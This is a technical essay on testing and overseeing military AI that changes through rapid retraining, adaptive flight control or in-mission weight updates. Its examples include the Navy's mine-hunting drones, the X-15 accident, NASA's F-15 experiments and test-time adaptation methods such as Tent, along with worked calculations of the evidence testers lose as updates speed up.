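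A small interceptor has no pilot on board to do this, but it can carry a run-time monitor, which is separate software that checks a system's actions and blocks or replaces those outside set limits. Later work on the X-62A included tests of improved safety rules of this kind, according to the Air Force Test Center. Such rules can keep an interceptor out of closed airspace, but they cannot identify its target as a helicopter if only the camera model can recognise one.

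### Project AMMO and practice in Ukraine

Project AMMO is closer to routine military use. The US Navy searches for mines with underwater drones, whose software picks out suspicious shapes in sonar images. A model that works over sand may fail over rock or debris, so the Navy often has to retrain it for new waters. In autumn 2022 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, hired five firms to develop tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying these models, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication.

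The DIU officer leading the project said in a 2024 Bloomberg report carried by gCaptain that the Navy now needs less than a week to deploy an updated model, down from six months. Crews no longer have to take the drones out of the ocean, because the Navy sends new models when the drones surface. Domino, one of the five firms, says retraining time fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment time from 6 months to 6 days, so a full cycle takes 12 days if one stage follows the other.

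The Navy is paying for more of this retraining. It awarded Domino $16.5 million in April 2025 for work that included retraining, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). A year later it awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, Stone (2026) reported in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino*. The company's chief operating officer told Stone that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week rather than a year. This was an example of what the software could do, not an account of a completed deployment.

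The reported times come from the project's managers and a contractor with an interest in the result. The times agree closely enough to make a large reduction believable, but they do not show how many mines each new version misses that the previous one found. Sailors review images before the Navy clears a shipping zone, which should catch false alarms. But if they see only the images the software flagged, they will not catch the mines it missed.

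Ukraine has both the data and the motive for a similar cycle. There is much less public evidence about how often retrained models reach Ukrainian drones and what tests they pass first. The existence of the Brave1 Dataroom does not show that models are updated weekly or daily.

### When supervision becomes nominal

Human supervision is in name only when the person approving a retrained version cannot obtain, in the time available, evidence that would justify refusing it. Even a signed approval then adds little to the developers' own opinion of their work.

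The time needed for testing gives a rough measure of where this happens. Suppose a test range can fly 20 independent interceptor trials a day and spends the whole interval between updates testing the next version. Even if there are no failures, a shorter interval supports a much weaker claim:

| Time between updates | Trials | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 600 | 0.5% |
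| 7 days | 140 | 2.1% |
| 1 day | 20 | 14% |

Testers can show in a day that an update is a large improvement, but they learn little in that time about rare and serious errors. Suppose the current interceptor stops 40 percent of fast drones, and the new version stops 15 out of 20 in one day of trials. That result supports a success rate of at least 54 percent. If the same 20 trials also included aircraft that the interceptor must not attack, and it attacked none of them, the rate of such attacks could still be as high as 14 percent.

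Experience in the field doesn't make up for missing test evidence if versions change quickly. If crews fly 30,000 missions a year and the version changes weekly, they fly each version about 580 times. An error that occurs once in 1,000 flights would more likely than not go without appearing before the next version arrived. As with test flights, crews can't simply pool the records of different versions.

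Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that updates may come "in hours and days, not months and years", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The military used to upgrade comparable software every couple of years, with several stages of testing. Shanahan warned that a model would become outdated in a conflict without regular updates, and that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to cut testing short. He suggested training specialists to test AI within military units, since sending every update to a central facility would be too slow in wartime. A unit would still need enough targets and flights to find rare errors.

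In June 2026 President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). That order concerned AI adoption in general, while the Pentagon instruction "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September, deals more directly with how software changes.

The instruction encourages developers to use AI to deliver software faster, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A human must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Developers must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. Pentagon organisations must also verify that an AI system's performance benchmarks are sufficient before deployment and monitor them during operation. These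 controls are useful, and the records would help a tester trace a new error to its source. But if AI tools produce changes faster than reviewers can examine them, their approval can become a formality too.

### Automated tests and staged release

Much of the testing can happen without flying. Replaying 30,000 recorded pursuits of 20 seconds each would take about 167 hours on one computer at normal speed, but less than two hours on 100 computers. Testers could run the full set overnight on every version, and software could block any version that failed an old case. For errors that show up in recordings, automated testing can keep pace with daily updates.

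The recordings are least useful for the new cases where an update matters most. A library built before the jet drone appeared contains no jet drones, and adding them requires footage and labels. Replay also stops being informative once the new version would steer differently from what was recorded. The X-62A pilots' reactions to behaviour that had looked good in simulation suggest that simulators alone are not enough to test what replay can't.

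Automation also makes it easy to try many versions until one passes. A test at 95 percent confidence has about a one in 20 chance of passing a version whose failure rate is right at the limit. If engineers submit 20 such versions, each tested on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. Reusing the same cases creates another problem, because developers gradually learn which versions do well on them. Testers can raise the standard as the number of attempts grows, refresh the cases, and record the versions that failed.

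In a staged release, crews install the new version on a few units first and expand its use if nothing goes wrong. This protects well against common failures. But if 5 percent of the fleet carries the new version for a week, it makes only about 29 of the 580 flights, and a clean record supports an upper limit of about 10 percent on its failure rate. The new version can gather more evidence by running silently on other interceptors while the old version steers, if their computers can handle both. As with replay, this shows only where the two versions first disagree.

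Software companies rely on staged release partly because they can reverse most mistakes, but reinstalling old weights does not undo a strike on a helicopter. An armed force that needs a hurried update can reduce this risk by restricting where the updated interceptors fly. They could hunt jet drones in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, while interceptors with the older version continue to operate near airports until the new version has a longer record. The areas covered by the older version would have weaker protection against jet drones, and crews would have to know which version each interceptor carries.

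## On-board parameter adaptation during a mission

If an interceptor loses part of a propeller in flight, its autopilot may have about a second to compensate for the changed effect of its motor commands, so retraining the software, even within a day, would be far too slow. Since the 1950s, engineers have worked on this problem through adaptive control, in which a fixed rule adjusts a few of the controller's parameters while the vehicle is moving.

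### A rule that adjusts one number

A simple adaptive controller uses a reference model, a small calculation of how a healthy vehicle would respond. The controller compares the vehicle's motion with the model's and adjusts a parameter to reduce the difference.

Suppose a gust sets the interceptor rolling at 2 radians per second, or about 115 degrees per second. Write x for its roll rate and x_m for the roll rate in the reference model, which falls at a rate of 4·x_m. The autopilot runs the motors against the roll, so that x changes at the rate

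b · k · x

Here b is how strongly the drone responds to motor commands, and k is the adjustable parameter, which is negative because the motors oppose the roll. A healthy drone has b = 1 and k = −4, so it matches the model. The broken propeller halves b to 0.5, and k would now have to be −8 to restore the intended response. (Real damage would also twist the drone steadily to one side, which would need a second parameter.) The controller cannot measure b, but it can calculate the error, e = x − x_m, and change k at the rate

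−γ · e · x

where γ, the adaptation gain, sets how fast k moves. Multiplying by x makes the correction work for rolls in either direction. The table shows the first four steps with γ = 10 and an update every tenth of a second, which is slower than a real autopilot but keeps the arithmetic short.

| Time (s) | Roll rate x | Model x_m | Error e | Parameter k | Change in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
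| 0.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | −4.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.40 | −4.00 | −0.64 |
| 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.56 | −4.64 | −0.72 |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.55 | −5.36 | −0.54 |

The adjustments die away with the roll, and k settles near −6.6, short of the correct value of −8. Another gust would move k closer to −8, so the drone's response to the second gust depends partly on the first.

Designers usually add fixed limits. In this example the software keeps k between −12 and −2, whatever the rule calculates, and resets it to −4 at landing.

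### What a stability proof guarantees

Engineers can prove that this rule works, given certain assumptions. The usual method, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to find a quantity that measures everything currently wrong and show that it never grows. Write k* for the ideal value, −8, and let

V = e²/2 + b(k − k*)²/(2γ)

The error changes at the rate −4e + b(k − k*)x, so the first term of V changes at the rate −4e² + b(k − k*)xe. Because k changes at the rate −γex, the second term changes at the rate −b(k − k*)xe. The parts containing k cancel, so V changes at the rate −4e², which is never positive, and V cannot rise.

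At the start, e is zero and V is 0.4. Since e²/2 can never exceed V, the error never exceeds 0.89 radians per second, and it shrinks towards zero over time. The proof does not show that k reaches −8, and k does not reach it in the example.

In the same calculation, a higher adaptation gain gives a smaller maximum error, 0.09 with γ = 1,000. But the proof assumes that the motors respond instantly and without limit, that the sensors are exact, that b is positive and constant, and that the equation describes the drone's motion completely.

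Real vehicles violate these assumptions. Suppose the damaged propeller makes the roll sensor's reading oscillate with an amplitude of 0.1 radians per second, at a frequency too high for the motors to counter. The vibration appears in both x and e, so when the rule multiplies them together, the product includes the vibration's square. The square has a positive average, so k drifts in one direction and the controller's corrections grow steadily stronger without need. With γ = 10, k moves by 0.05 per second, or 3 in a minute. With γ = 1,000, it moves by 5 every second.

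In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) simulated a simple system with a fast response that the controller's designer had left out of the model. With a constant command of 0.3, a disturbance about 50,000 times smaller made the system unstable at one frequency. At another frequency, the output seemed to settle while a parameter drifted until the controller failed. They found the same weakness in all the leading adaptive methods they analysed and concluded that none was fit for practical use.

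When Rohrs and colleagues published a journal version of the result in 1985, the editor added a commentary because the paper had already provoked years of discussion. Designers now have several defences, including limiting the parameters, making them decay slowly towards zero, and using dead zones, which hold the parameters fixed when the error is small. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used parameter limits to prove stability even when the designer's equations omit some of the vehicle's motion. Their proof covers linear systems in which the controller can measure every relevant quantity.

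### The X-15 accident

One of the three X-15s, rocket aircraft that flew to the edge of space, used an earlier, different rule to adjust its controller's gain, the strength of its corrections. The gain had to vary widely because control surfaces that work well in thick air do very little at high altitude. The system raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it if the oscillation grew past a set size, so engineers did not have to predict the right gain for every speed and altitude.

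The X-15's adaptive flight control system flew 65 times. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that it gave a nearly constant response across flight conditions and better handling during re-entry. The paper also reports that pilot commands and stray signals could lower the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes rose beyond the stable level, which made the aircraft's motions grow.

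On 15 November 1967, the motor of an experimental probe on an X-15 began arcing at about 90,000 feet and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, drifted off heading, entered a spin and recovered from it into an upside-down dive. The adaptive controller then began swinging the control surfaces back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that, as of 2014, this was the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

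The adaptive system's share of the blame is debatable. In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr attribute the break-up itself to the oscillating control surfaces. They also blame untested equipment, a confusing display and ground controllers who kept telling Adams that he looked good. Adams would probably have prevented the oscillation if he had switched off the adaptive system when he took manual control, as the procedure required. But engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain.

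Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, attribute more of the crash to the controller. They simulated the flight with one control surface losing 80 percent of its effectiveness. The aircraft was lost with the original controller but recovered with a modern adaptive one. They conclude that a modern controller would have flown all 200 or so X-15 flights safely. A simulation can't support such a strong claim, especially when it assumed the size of the fault and did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin. But it is reasonable evidence that a better adaptation rule would have coped with this kind of fault.

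Later designers built adaptation around a controller they already trusted. NASA (2015) describes a system for its Space Launch System rocket in which a conventional controller provides most of the control. The adaptive part strengthens its corrections when errors are large and weakens them when it detects unwanted oscillation. Engineers tested the system on an F/A-18 jet over more than 100 rocket-like trajectories. In the same account, an engineer who studied the X-15 accident warns that designers relying only on simulation might have missed the oscillation, which a classical pencil-and-paper method helped explain.

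### NASA's F-15 and guided bombs

NASA's experiments with a modified F-15 show that an adaptive system with a stability proof can still be unpleasant to fly. In the first phase, a neural network identified the aircraft's aerodynamic parameters. In the second, which began flying in early 2006, three small networks learned during flight and corrected the pitch, roll and yaw commands. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes each network as essentially a weighted sum of its inputs, with 23 weights across the three. A rule changed the weights every 0.0125 seconds according to a gain, an error and an input, much as in the drone example.

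These neural networks updated their weights online, but in practice this was closer to parameter adaptation, because the weights were few, had fixed limits and multiplied quantities engineers could name, such as the angle of attack.

To simulate damage, engineers froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching and a strong unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports an average rating for precise tracking of 4 without adaptation and 5 with it, so adaptation seemed to worsen the handling. The evidence is weak, since Bosworth and Williams-Hayes list only three ratings without adaptation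 and two with it for that case. Adaptation clearly improved pitch control in other tests, which simulated aerodynamic damage.

One pilot's corrections fell out of step with the aircraft's response, and the aircraft rocked from side to side. The other pilot had no such trouble with the same aircraft, learning rule and simulated failure. The networks had settled on different weights, perhaps because the pilots used the stick differently. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the rocking mainly to one weight in the pitch network. A change in a roll weight would have corrected it, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, which was meant to keep the system from learning too much, even while the aircraft rocked.

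The proof for this controller guaranteed that errors and weights would stay within bounds, but an aircraft can be hard to fly even within those bounds. Burken and colleagues also found a feedback loop like the one Rohrs had described. One input to the networks was so closely tied to the error that its weight grew whenever an error persisted. The larger weight strengthened the corrections, which caused oscillations and enlarged the error again. A delay of roughly 50 to 60 milliseconds between the networks and the flight computer made this worse.

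Engineers removed that input, simplified the dead zones, slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres and made the weights decay. In rolling manoeuvres with the frozen stabilator, the largest roll-rate error fell to 7 degrees per second, compared with about 14 without adaptation, and the average rating for precise tracking improved to 3. A tester should treat the redesigned rule as a new version, because flights under the old rule were a poor guide to how the aircraft would handle under the new one.

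Weapon designers also want adaptation because a conventional autopilot for a guided bomb needs an accurate aerodynamic model and a table of settings for different flight conditions. Calise (2000), in *Adaptive autopilot design for guided munitions*, proposed designing the controller for a single flight condition and letting a neural network correct for other conditions as the bomb falls. Burken and colleagues cite a 2006 paper by Sharma and Lavretsky on flight tests of an adaptive autopilot for precision-guided munitions. Cacan and Costello (2018) flight-tested a related idea on guided parachutes, whose handling can change if the canopy opens badly.

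A bomb flies only once, so each test drop contains the complete history of its adaptation. Testers can therefore count drops as they would for a fixed autopilot, though they still need enough of them. In *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles*, Fisher and Ridgely (2020), two engineers at the missile maker Raytheon, list less testing before flight and production among the savings that manufacturers want, and suggest that adaptive control may help. Adaptive control can reduce the need to measure the aerodynamics in advance, but testers then have to examine how the adaptation rule behaves when those aerodynamics are unfamiliar.

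### Neural-Fly

Neural-Fly, developed at the California Institute of Technology, combines a larger neural network with a small set of adjustable numbers. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, first trained a network on 12 minutes of flight data, two minutes at each of six wind speeds. The network's weights then stayed fixed. Its outputs describe patterns in how air pushes on the drone, and in flight the controller adjusts only the coefficients that mix those patterns:

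estimated wind force = φ(x) · a

Here φ is the fixed network, x describes the drone's current motion, and a is the set of coefficients. The controller updates a using the drone's distance from its intended path and the error in its force estimate.

The team flew a 2.6-kilogram drone in a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives its average distance from the intended path in centimetres. The middle column shows the same kind of adaptation without the trained network.

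| Wind speed (m/s) | Conventional controller | Adaptation alone | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 | 21.6 | 11.2 | 8.7 |

Adaptation accounts for much of the improvement, and the trained network adds more. The last two rows show results in winds stronger than any in the training data, which stopped at 6.1 metres per second. A network trained on a different, lighter drone did almost as well, with an error of 9.4 centimetres in the strongest wind. Outdoors, with GPS and a gentle breeze, Neural-Fly's average error was 7.5 centimetres.

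These results are impressive, but each wind-tunnel figure comes from six laps lasting about 38 seconds in total, which is enough to compare average accuracy but far too little to find a rare instability. The team also offers a proof that errors shrink quickly and stay small despite imperfect training. Part of the proof depends on a training method that limits how sharply the network's output can change.

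O'Connell and colleagues give two reasons against updating the whole network in flight. Such updates were too slow for a flight controller that must act about 100 times a second, and they could produce unpredictable outputs that destabilise the drone. Faster computers reduce the delay but not the risk of unpredictable outputs.

### Which kinds of adjustment count as learning

In flight, an interceptor may adjust its estimate of where the target is, its estimate of how its own body responds, and its rule for recognising targets. Engineers sometimes call all three adaptation, although errors in each have different consequences.

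Trackers commonly estimate a target's position with a Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with a new measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two. Suppose the filter predicts that a drone is 500 metres away, with a typical error of 10 metres, and the radar measures 520 metres, with a typical error of 20. Squaring the errors gives 100 and 400, so the filter moves its estimate 100/(100 + 400), or one fifth, of the way to the measurement. The new estimate is 504 metres, with a typical error of about 9.

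This is arguably learning, because the filter keeps an estimate and corrects it by comparing predictions with measurements, as adaptive control does. Filtering and adaptive control can be nearly the same calculation. O'Connell and colleagues, for example, describe the version of their controller without a trained network as a Kalman filter with an extra term for the drone's distance from its path.

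The argument against counting target tracking as learning is that a target's position is a fact about the present situation. If an engineer replays the whole radar track to a fresh copy of the filter, the copy will produce the same estimate, so nothing about how the filter handles tracks has changed. An interceptor with a broken propeller, however, responds to the same gust with different motor commands after it adapts. By the broad definition of learning, tracking a target is therefore not learning, but adapting to a broken propeller is.

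Control engineers disagree about whether to call this learning. The definition of "self-adaptive" that NASA used for the X-15 includes measurement, evaluation and adjustment, but not learning. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes the aim of adaptive control as controlling uncertain systems "through adaptation and learning". When the autopilot changes k, it changes its response through experience, even though it does so to keep the drone behaving as its designers intended. Those who resist the word "learning" can point to that purpose, which is a good reason to worry less about the change.

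Changing how the interceptor recognises targets is learning on either view, even if only one number changes. For example, a rule that raises the detection threshold after false alarms affects which objects the interceptor pursues. The number of parameters changed is therefore a poor measure of how much a change matters.

### How far the test evidence carries over

Suppose testers accept the autopilot as a package that includes the rule, the range from −12 to −2, the starting value of −4 and the reset at landing. During many flights k will differ from −4, so the frozen-model assumption is false for k. The test evidence can still apply to later flights because every trial began at −4 and included whatever adaptation followed, so the 1 percent limit from 300 clean flights still holds.

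However, adaptation matters most in unusual conditions. If only ten of those flights involved a damaged propeller, the limit for damaged drones is 26 percent. A controller may also need time to adjust after damage. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a flight in which engineers deliberately reduced an aircraft's roll stability. The controller soon adjusted, but only after large initial errors. An interceptor damaged a second before impact may not have time to recover.

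Testing every combination of upper and lower limits is practical for two parameters, but the F-15's 23 weights have more than eight million combinations. Testing with the parameters held fixed is also not enough. In one simulation by Rohrs and colleagues, the system became violently unstable while its parameters were still at values that standard analysis classed as stable. Tests therefore have to run the rule that adjusts the parameters, with realistic delays and vibration.

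The limits also need a justification. A k of −12 might suit a badly damaged drone, but it would make a healthy one's corrections three times as strong as intended. If that causes oscillation, the range is too wide, however well the software enforces it. The X-15's gain, for example, had a maximum, but the system was known to have problems near it.

A disagreement rate based on motor commands would be close to 100 percent in windy weather, because the adapted autopilot is supposed to issue different commands. Testers need to compare flight paths and outcomes instead. An adaptive autopilot may match the accepted behaviour more closely than a fixed one, since a damaged drone with a fixed autopilot no longer flies as it did in the trials.

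The reset prevents small errors from building up across flights. Without it, vibration might shift k slightly on every mission, and testers would again need to examine long histories. Resetting in mid-flight is riskier, because a damaged drone may be uncontrollable at the original setting. Engineers can record k throughout each flight and check whether it stayed within the values seen in testing. A parameter stuck at its limit, as one pitch weight was in the F-15 tests, suggests that the vehicle needs more correction than the designers allowed for.

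A detection threshold can also have a fixed rule, a range and a reset, but they provide less assurance than they do for an autopilot. An autopilot can measure many times a second how far the drone is from its intended motion, but the camera software rarely receives data during a flight showing whether an object it ignored was an attack drone. If a rule raises the threshold after real targets are mistaken for false alarms, the interceptor will miss more drones and may receive no error signal to lower the threshold again.

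## Weight updates during a mission

A network that trains during a mission changes its weights by the same step that set them in the first place:

w' = w − η · ∇L

If one weight is 0.80, the slope of the loss for that weight (∇L) is 2 and the learning rate (η) is 0.01, the new weight is 0.80 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.78. An interceptor's computer can do this arithmetic, but calculating the loss requires the right answer for each frame, and nobody supplies it while the interceptor is closing on an object.

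The software has to use a substitute, which can be the network's own predictions, an outcome that arrives later or a reward for success. Any of these can be wrong and train the network towards a mistake.

### Training on confidence

Most research on updating vision models in use concerns test-time adaptation, in which a network adjusts to unlabelled images as they arrive. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, replaced the missing answer with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the network is:

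H = −Σ p · ln p

The sum runs over the categories, and p is the probability that the network gives each one. If it gives "drone" and "helicopter" 0.5 each, H is 0.69, and if it gives them 0.9 and 0.1, H falls to 0.33. Reducing H makes predictions more confident, whether or not they are right. The method can still work because confident predictions are right more often than less confident ones, as Wang and colleagues found on corrupted images.

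Tent changes few parameters. Many vision networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal:

output = γ · (signal − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the signal's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift set during training. All four normally stay fixed in use. Tent recalculates μ and σ for each batch of images, then takes a gradient step on γ and β, which make up less than 1 percent of the network's parameters. The step comes after the prediction, so it affects only the next batch.

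A milder variant recalculates μ and σ for each batch but leaves γ and β unchanged. It takes no gradient step and carries nothing over from one batch to the next. Replaying a batch gives the same outputs, so this is not learning in the broad sense. However, the score for one picture now depends on the other pictures in its batch. Standard tests use batches of varied photographs, while an interceptor's last 64 frames probably all show the same object.

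On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small photographs degraded by noise, blur and similar effects, an unadapted network got 40.8 percent wrong. Recalculating the statistics reduced the error rate to 17.3 percent, and Tent reduced it to 14.3 percent. On the larger ImageNet-C, the error rate was 49.9 percent with recalculated statistics and 44.0 percent with Tent. But Tent raised the error rate from 71.3 to 79.8 percent when a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographs of house numbers. That network was mostly wrong before Tent was applied, so its confidence was a poor guide to the correct answers.

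### How confident mistakes spread

Suppose the interceptor's camera model reports an attack drone whenever its score p is above 0.5, and

p = 1/(1 + e^−(s + b))

where s is a number that the fixed part of the network calculates from the image, and b is a single adjustable shift that starts at 0. Each batch contains an attack drone (s = 2), a helicopter in haze (s = 1), a helicopter in clear air (s = −0.4) and an airliner (s = −1.2). At first the model mistakes the hazy helicopter for a drone and gets the other three right.

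With two categories, an entropy step changes b by η · (s + b) · p(1 − p) for each image. Each image therefore pushes b towards the answer the model already gives for it. The drone and the hazy helicopter push b up by a total of 0.41, and the other two push it down by 0.31. With η = 2, b rises by 0.19. The table shows the score for "attack drone" as the same batch repeats.

| Updates | b | Attack drone | Helicopter in haze | Helicopter in clear air | Airliner | Wrong |
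|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 1 of 4 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 1 of 4 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 2 of 4 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 3 of 4 |

Average entropy, the only measure available to the software, improves from 0.54 to 0.34, but the model's error rate triples. Training with the right answers would have lowered b, and any value of b between −2 and −1 would classify all four images correctly.

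The outcome depends heavily on how confident the model is in its first mistake. If the hazy helicopter starts with a score of 0.55 instead of 0.73, the same rule lowers b. After two updates the model gets all four images right, so a test that stopped there would record a success. After five updates it rejects all four, including the attack drone.

A real network has far more parameters and changes them much less with each update, so mistakes usually take longer to spread. If the images are varied, their effects on the parameters may also balance out.

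### Collapse over long streams

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tested whether adapting models stay accurate over a long period. They applied two kinds of corruption at once to ImageNet photographs, fading one out as the other grew stronger, much as fog might give way to rain. They made nine runs at each of three difficulty levels, and each run contained 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the usual test. They described a model as collapsed when it became less accurate than the same network without adaptation. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

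| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculated statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA (entropy steps on selected images) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| RDumb (ETA's rule with a reset every 1,000 steps) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

All of the earlier methods except EATA eventually collapsed, including ETA. ETA had looked safe on the shorter test, where it scored 43.8 percent against 18.0 for the unadapted network. EATA penalises weights for moving away from their original values, but it fell below the baseline when Press and colleagues tried it on a different type of network. Restoring the original weights at regular intervals worked better than any of the more elaborate methods.

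At 25 frames per second, 7.5 million images would be about 83 hours of video, or 15,000 pursuits of 20 seconds. A camera pointed at the same sky for weeks would process a stream that long, but an interceptor that discards its updates after each flight never would.

Results look better in shorter tests. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no collapse in three methods, including Tent, over a stream of 256 batches. Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise rose from 74.4 percent on the first encounter to 76.4 percent on the second. However, the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) reports that Tent's error rate on the same image dataset can exceed 50 percent after ten rounds of corruptions. Both results can be right if the damage takes more than 256 batches to appear.

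### Recent methods and their costs

A common defence against collapse uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student trains at every step on answers from the teacher, whose weights are a slowly changing average of the student's. A typical rule sets the teacher's new weights to 99.9 percent of its current weights plus 0.1 percent of the student's. The original weights still contribute 37 percent of the teacher's weights after 1,000 steps, but less than 1 percent after 5,000. By then the student's errors have carried over into the teacher's weights, so the teacher supplies worse answers, which cause more errors.

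Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, broke this loop by freezing the teacher at its original weights. They tested four methods on five long image streams with two batch sizes, making 40 combinations. Accuracy ended at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted network in 21 combinations with the usual moving teacher, but in only three with a frozen one. In a simplified experiment on the streams that Press and colleagues designed, one training rule scored 5.8 percent with a moving teacher and 31.8 percent with a frozen one, while the unadapted network scored 16.8 percent.

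They also measured forgetting by counting negative flips, which are cases the original network got right and the adapted network got wrong. The rate of negative flips kept rising in most experiments with a moving teacher but stayed level with a frozen one. A model that trains in use can therefore keep losing old skills, whereas a retrained version loses them once, before testers examine it.

Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can improve. CoTTA, one of the four methods, scored 52.8 percent on one long stream with a moving teacher and 35.4 percent with a frozen one. In a related test, however, a slow-moving teacher was ahead after 20 repetitions of the stream but well behind after 100. The better choice depends on how long the system will run, which a designer may not know. It also depends on the learning rate. Multiplying CoTTA's learning rate by ten reduced its accuracy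 on a ten-category task from 56.0 to 10.3 percent, about the same as guessing. Crews without labelled images have no direct way to find the right setting.

Another approach resets the network only when it seems to be failing. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) describes a method that detects when predictions have become unusually concentrated on a few categories. It then restores the layers nearest the output first, because damage from wrong labels tends to begin there. The method classified 51.4, 42.8 and 22.2 percent of images correctly on the easy, medium and hard streams. The same underlying method with resets at fixed intervals scored 49.7, 40.1 and 15.4 percent, and the unadapted network scored 33.9, 16.9 and 1.3 percent. This is progress, but the best method still gets almost four in five hard images wrong. Some methods published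 in 2025 collapsed in the same tests.

Lim and colleagues point out that, without labels, software cannot distinguish a collapsed model from images that really do contain only a few categories. A raid by 50 identical drones would produce the same warning sign as a model that calls everything a drone. Unnecessary resets improved accuracy in their experiments, but those results were averaged over many images. An interceptor that loses a useful adjustment two seconds before impact may have no time to relearn it.

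Text models have similar problems. *CTTA-T* (2025) reports that all the existing methods it compared lost accuracy over long sequences of hard tasks, while its own method stayed stable or declined slightly.

### Delayed outcomes and rewards

A later outcome can provide a better label than the network's own confidence. An object that is a speck at 800 metres may be easy to recognise at 50, and the software can use the close-up classification to label the earlier frames. Training on those frames could teach the model to recognise drones from further away. But if the close-up classification is wrong, the software mislabels the entire pursuit.

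Reinforcement learning needs only a score for the result. In a simple version, the software picks an action at random, using probabilities that depend on the weights, and then makes rewarded actions more likely:

w' = w + η · R · ∇ ln p(action)

Here R is the reward and p(action) is the probability the software gave the action it chose. The sign is positive because the aim is to raise the reward rather than lower a loss. Suppose an interceptor is equally likely to attack from above or from behind, and R is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. With one adjustable number and η = 1, a single hit from above raises the probability of choosing that approach from 50 to 62 percent, even if attacks from behind succeed more often. Telling a 60 percent success rate from a 40 percent one with reasonable confidence would take about 95 attempts from each direction.

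Needing this much data is a serious obstacle in combat. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from 29 million games against itself over about 40 days. Such games use few resources, but every real engagement uses up an interceptor or risks a miss over a city. The software also has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict in order to find better ones.

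An interceptor rewarded for any impact would also be rewarded for ramming a helicopter. When an interceptor destroys itself on impact, its new weights are lost unless it transmits them first. If only the interceptors that return keep their updates, the fleet learns mainly from misses and aborted attacks.

### What testers lose

A tester who wants to reuse old results needs to know in advance how large the disagreement rate, d, could become. The image experiments suggest that it can become very large. On the easy streams, Tent was about 30 percentage points less accurate than the unadapted network, so the two must have disagreed on at least about 30 percent of images, even though Tent changes less than 1 percent of the parameters. RDumb improved accuracy by about 15 points, so it must have disagreed with the unadapted network on at least about 15 percent. Because an adapting model is supposed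 to differ from the accepted version when conditions change, the bound p_old + d is of little use even when adaptation succeeds.

Limiting how far the weights can move does not by itself limit d. In the worked example, the classification of the helicopter in clear air changed to "drone" once b had risen by just over 0.4. Engineers would have to prove that no permitted change in the weights alters an important decision, which is much harder for a large vision network than for an autopilot with a few bounded control parameters.

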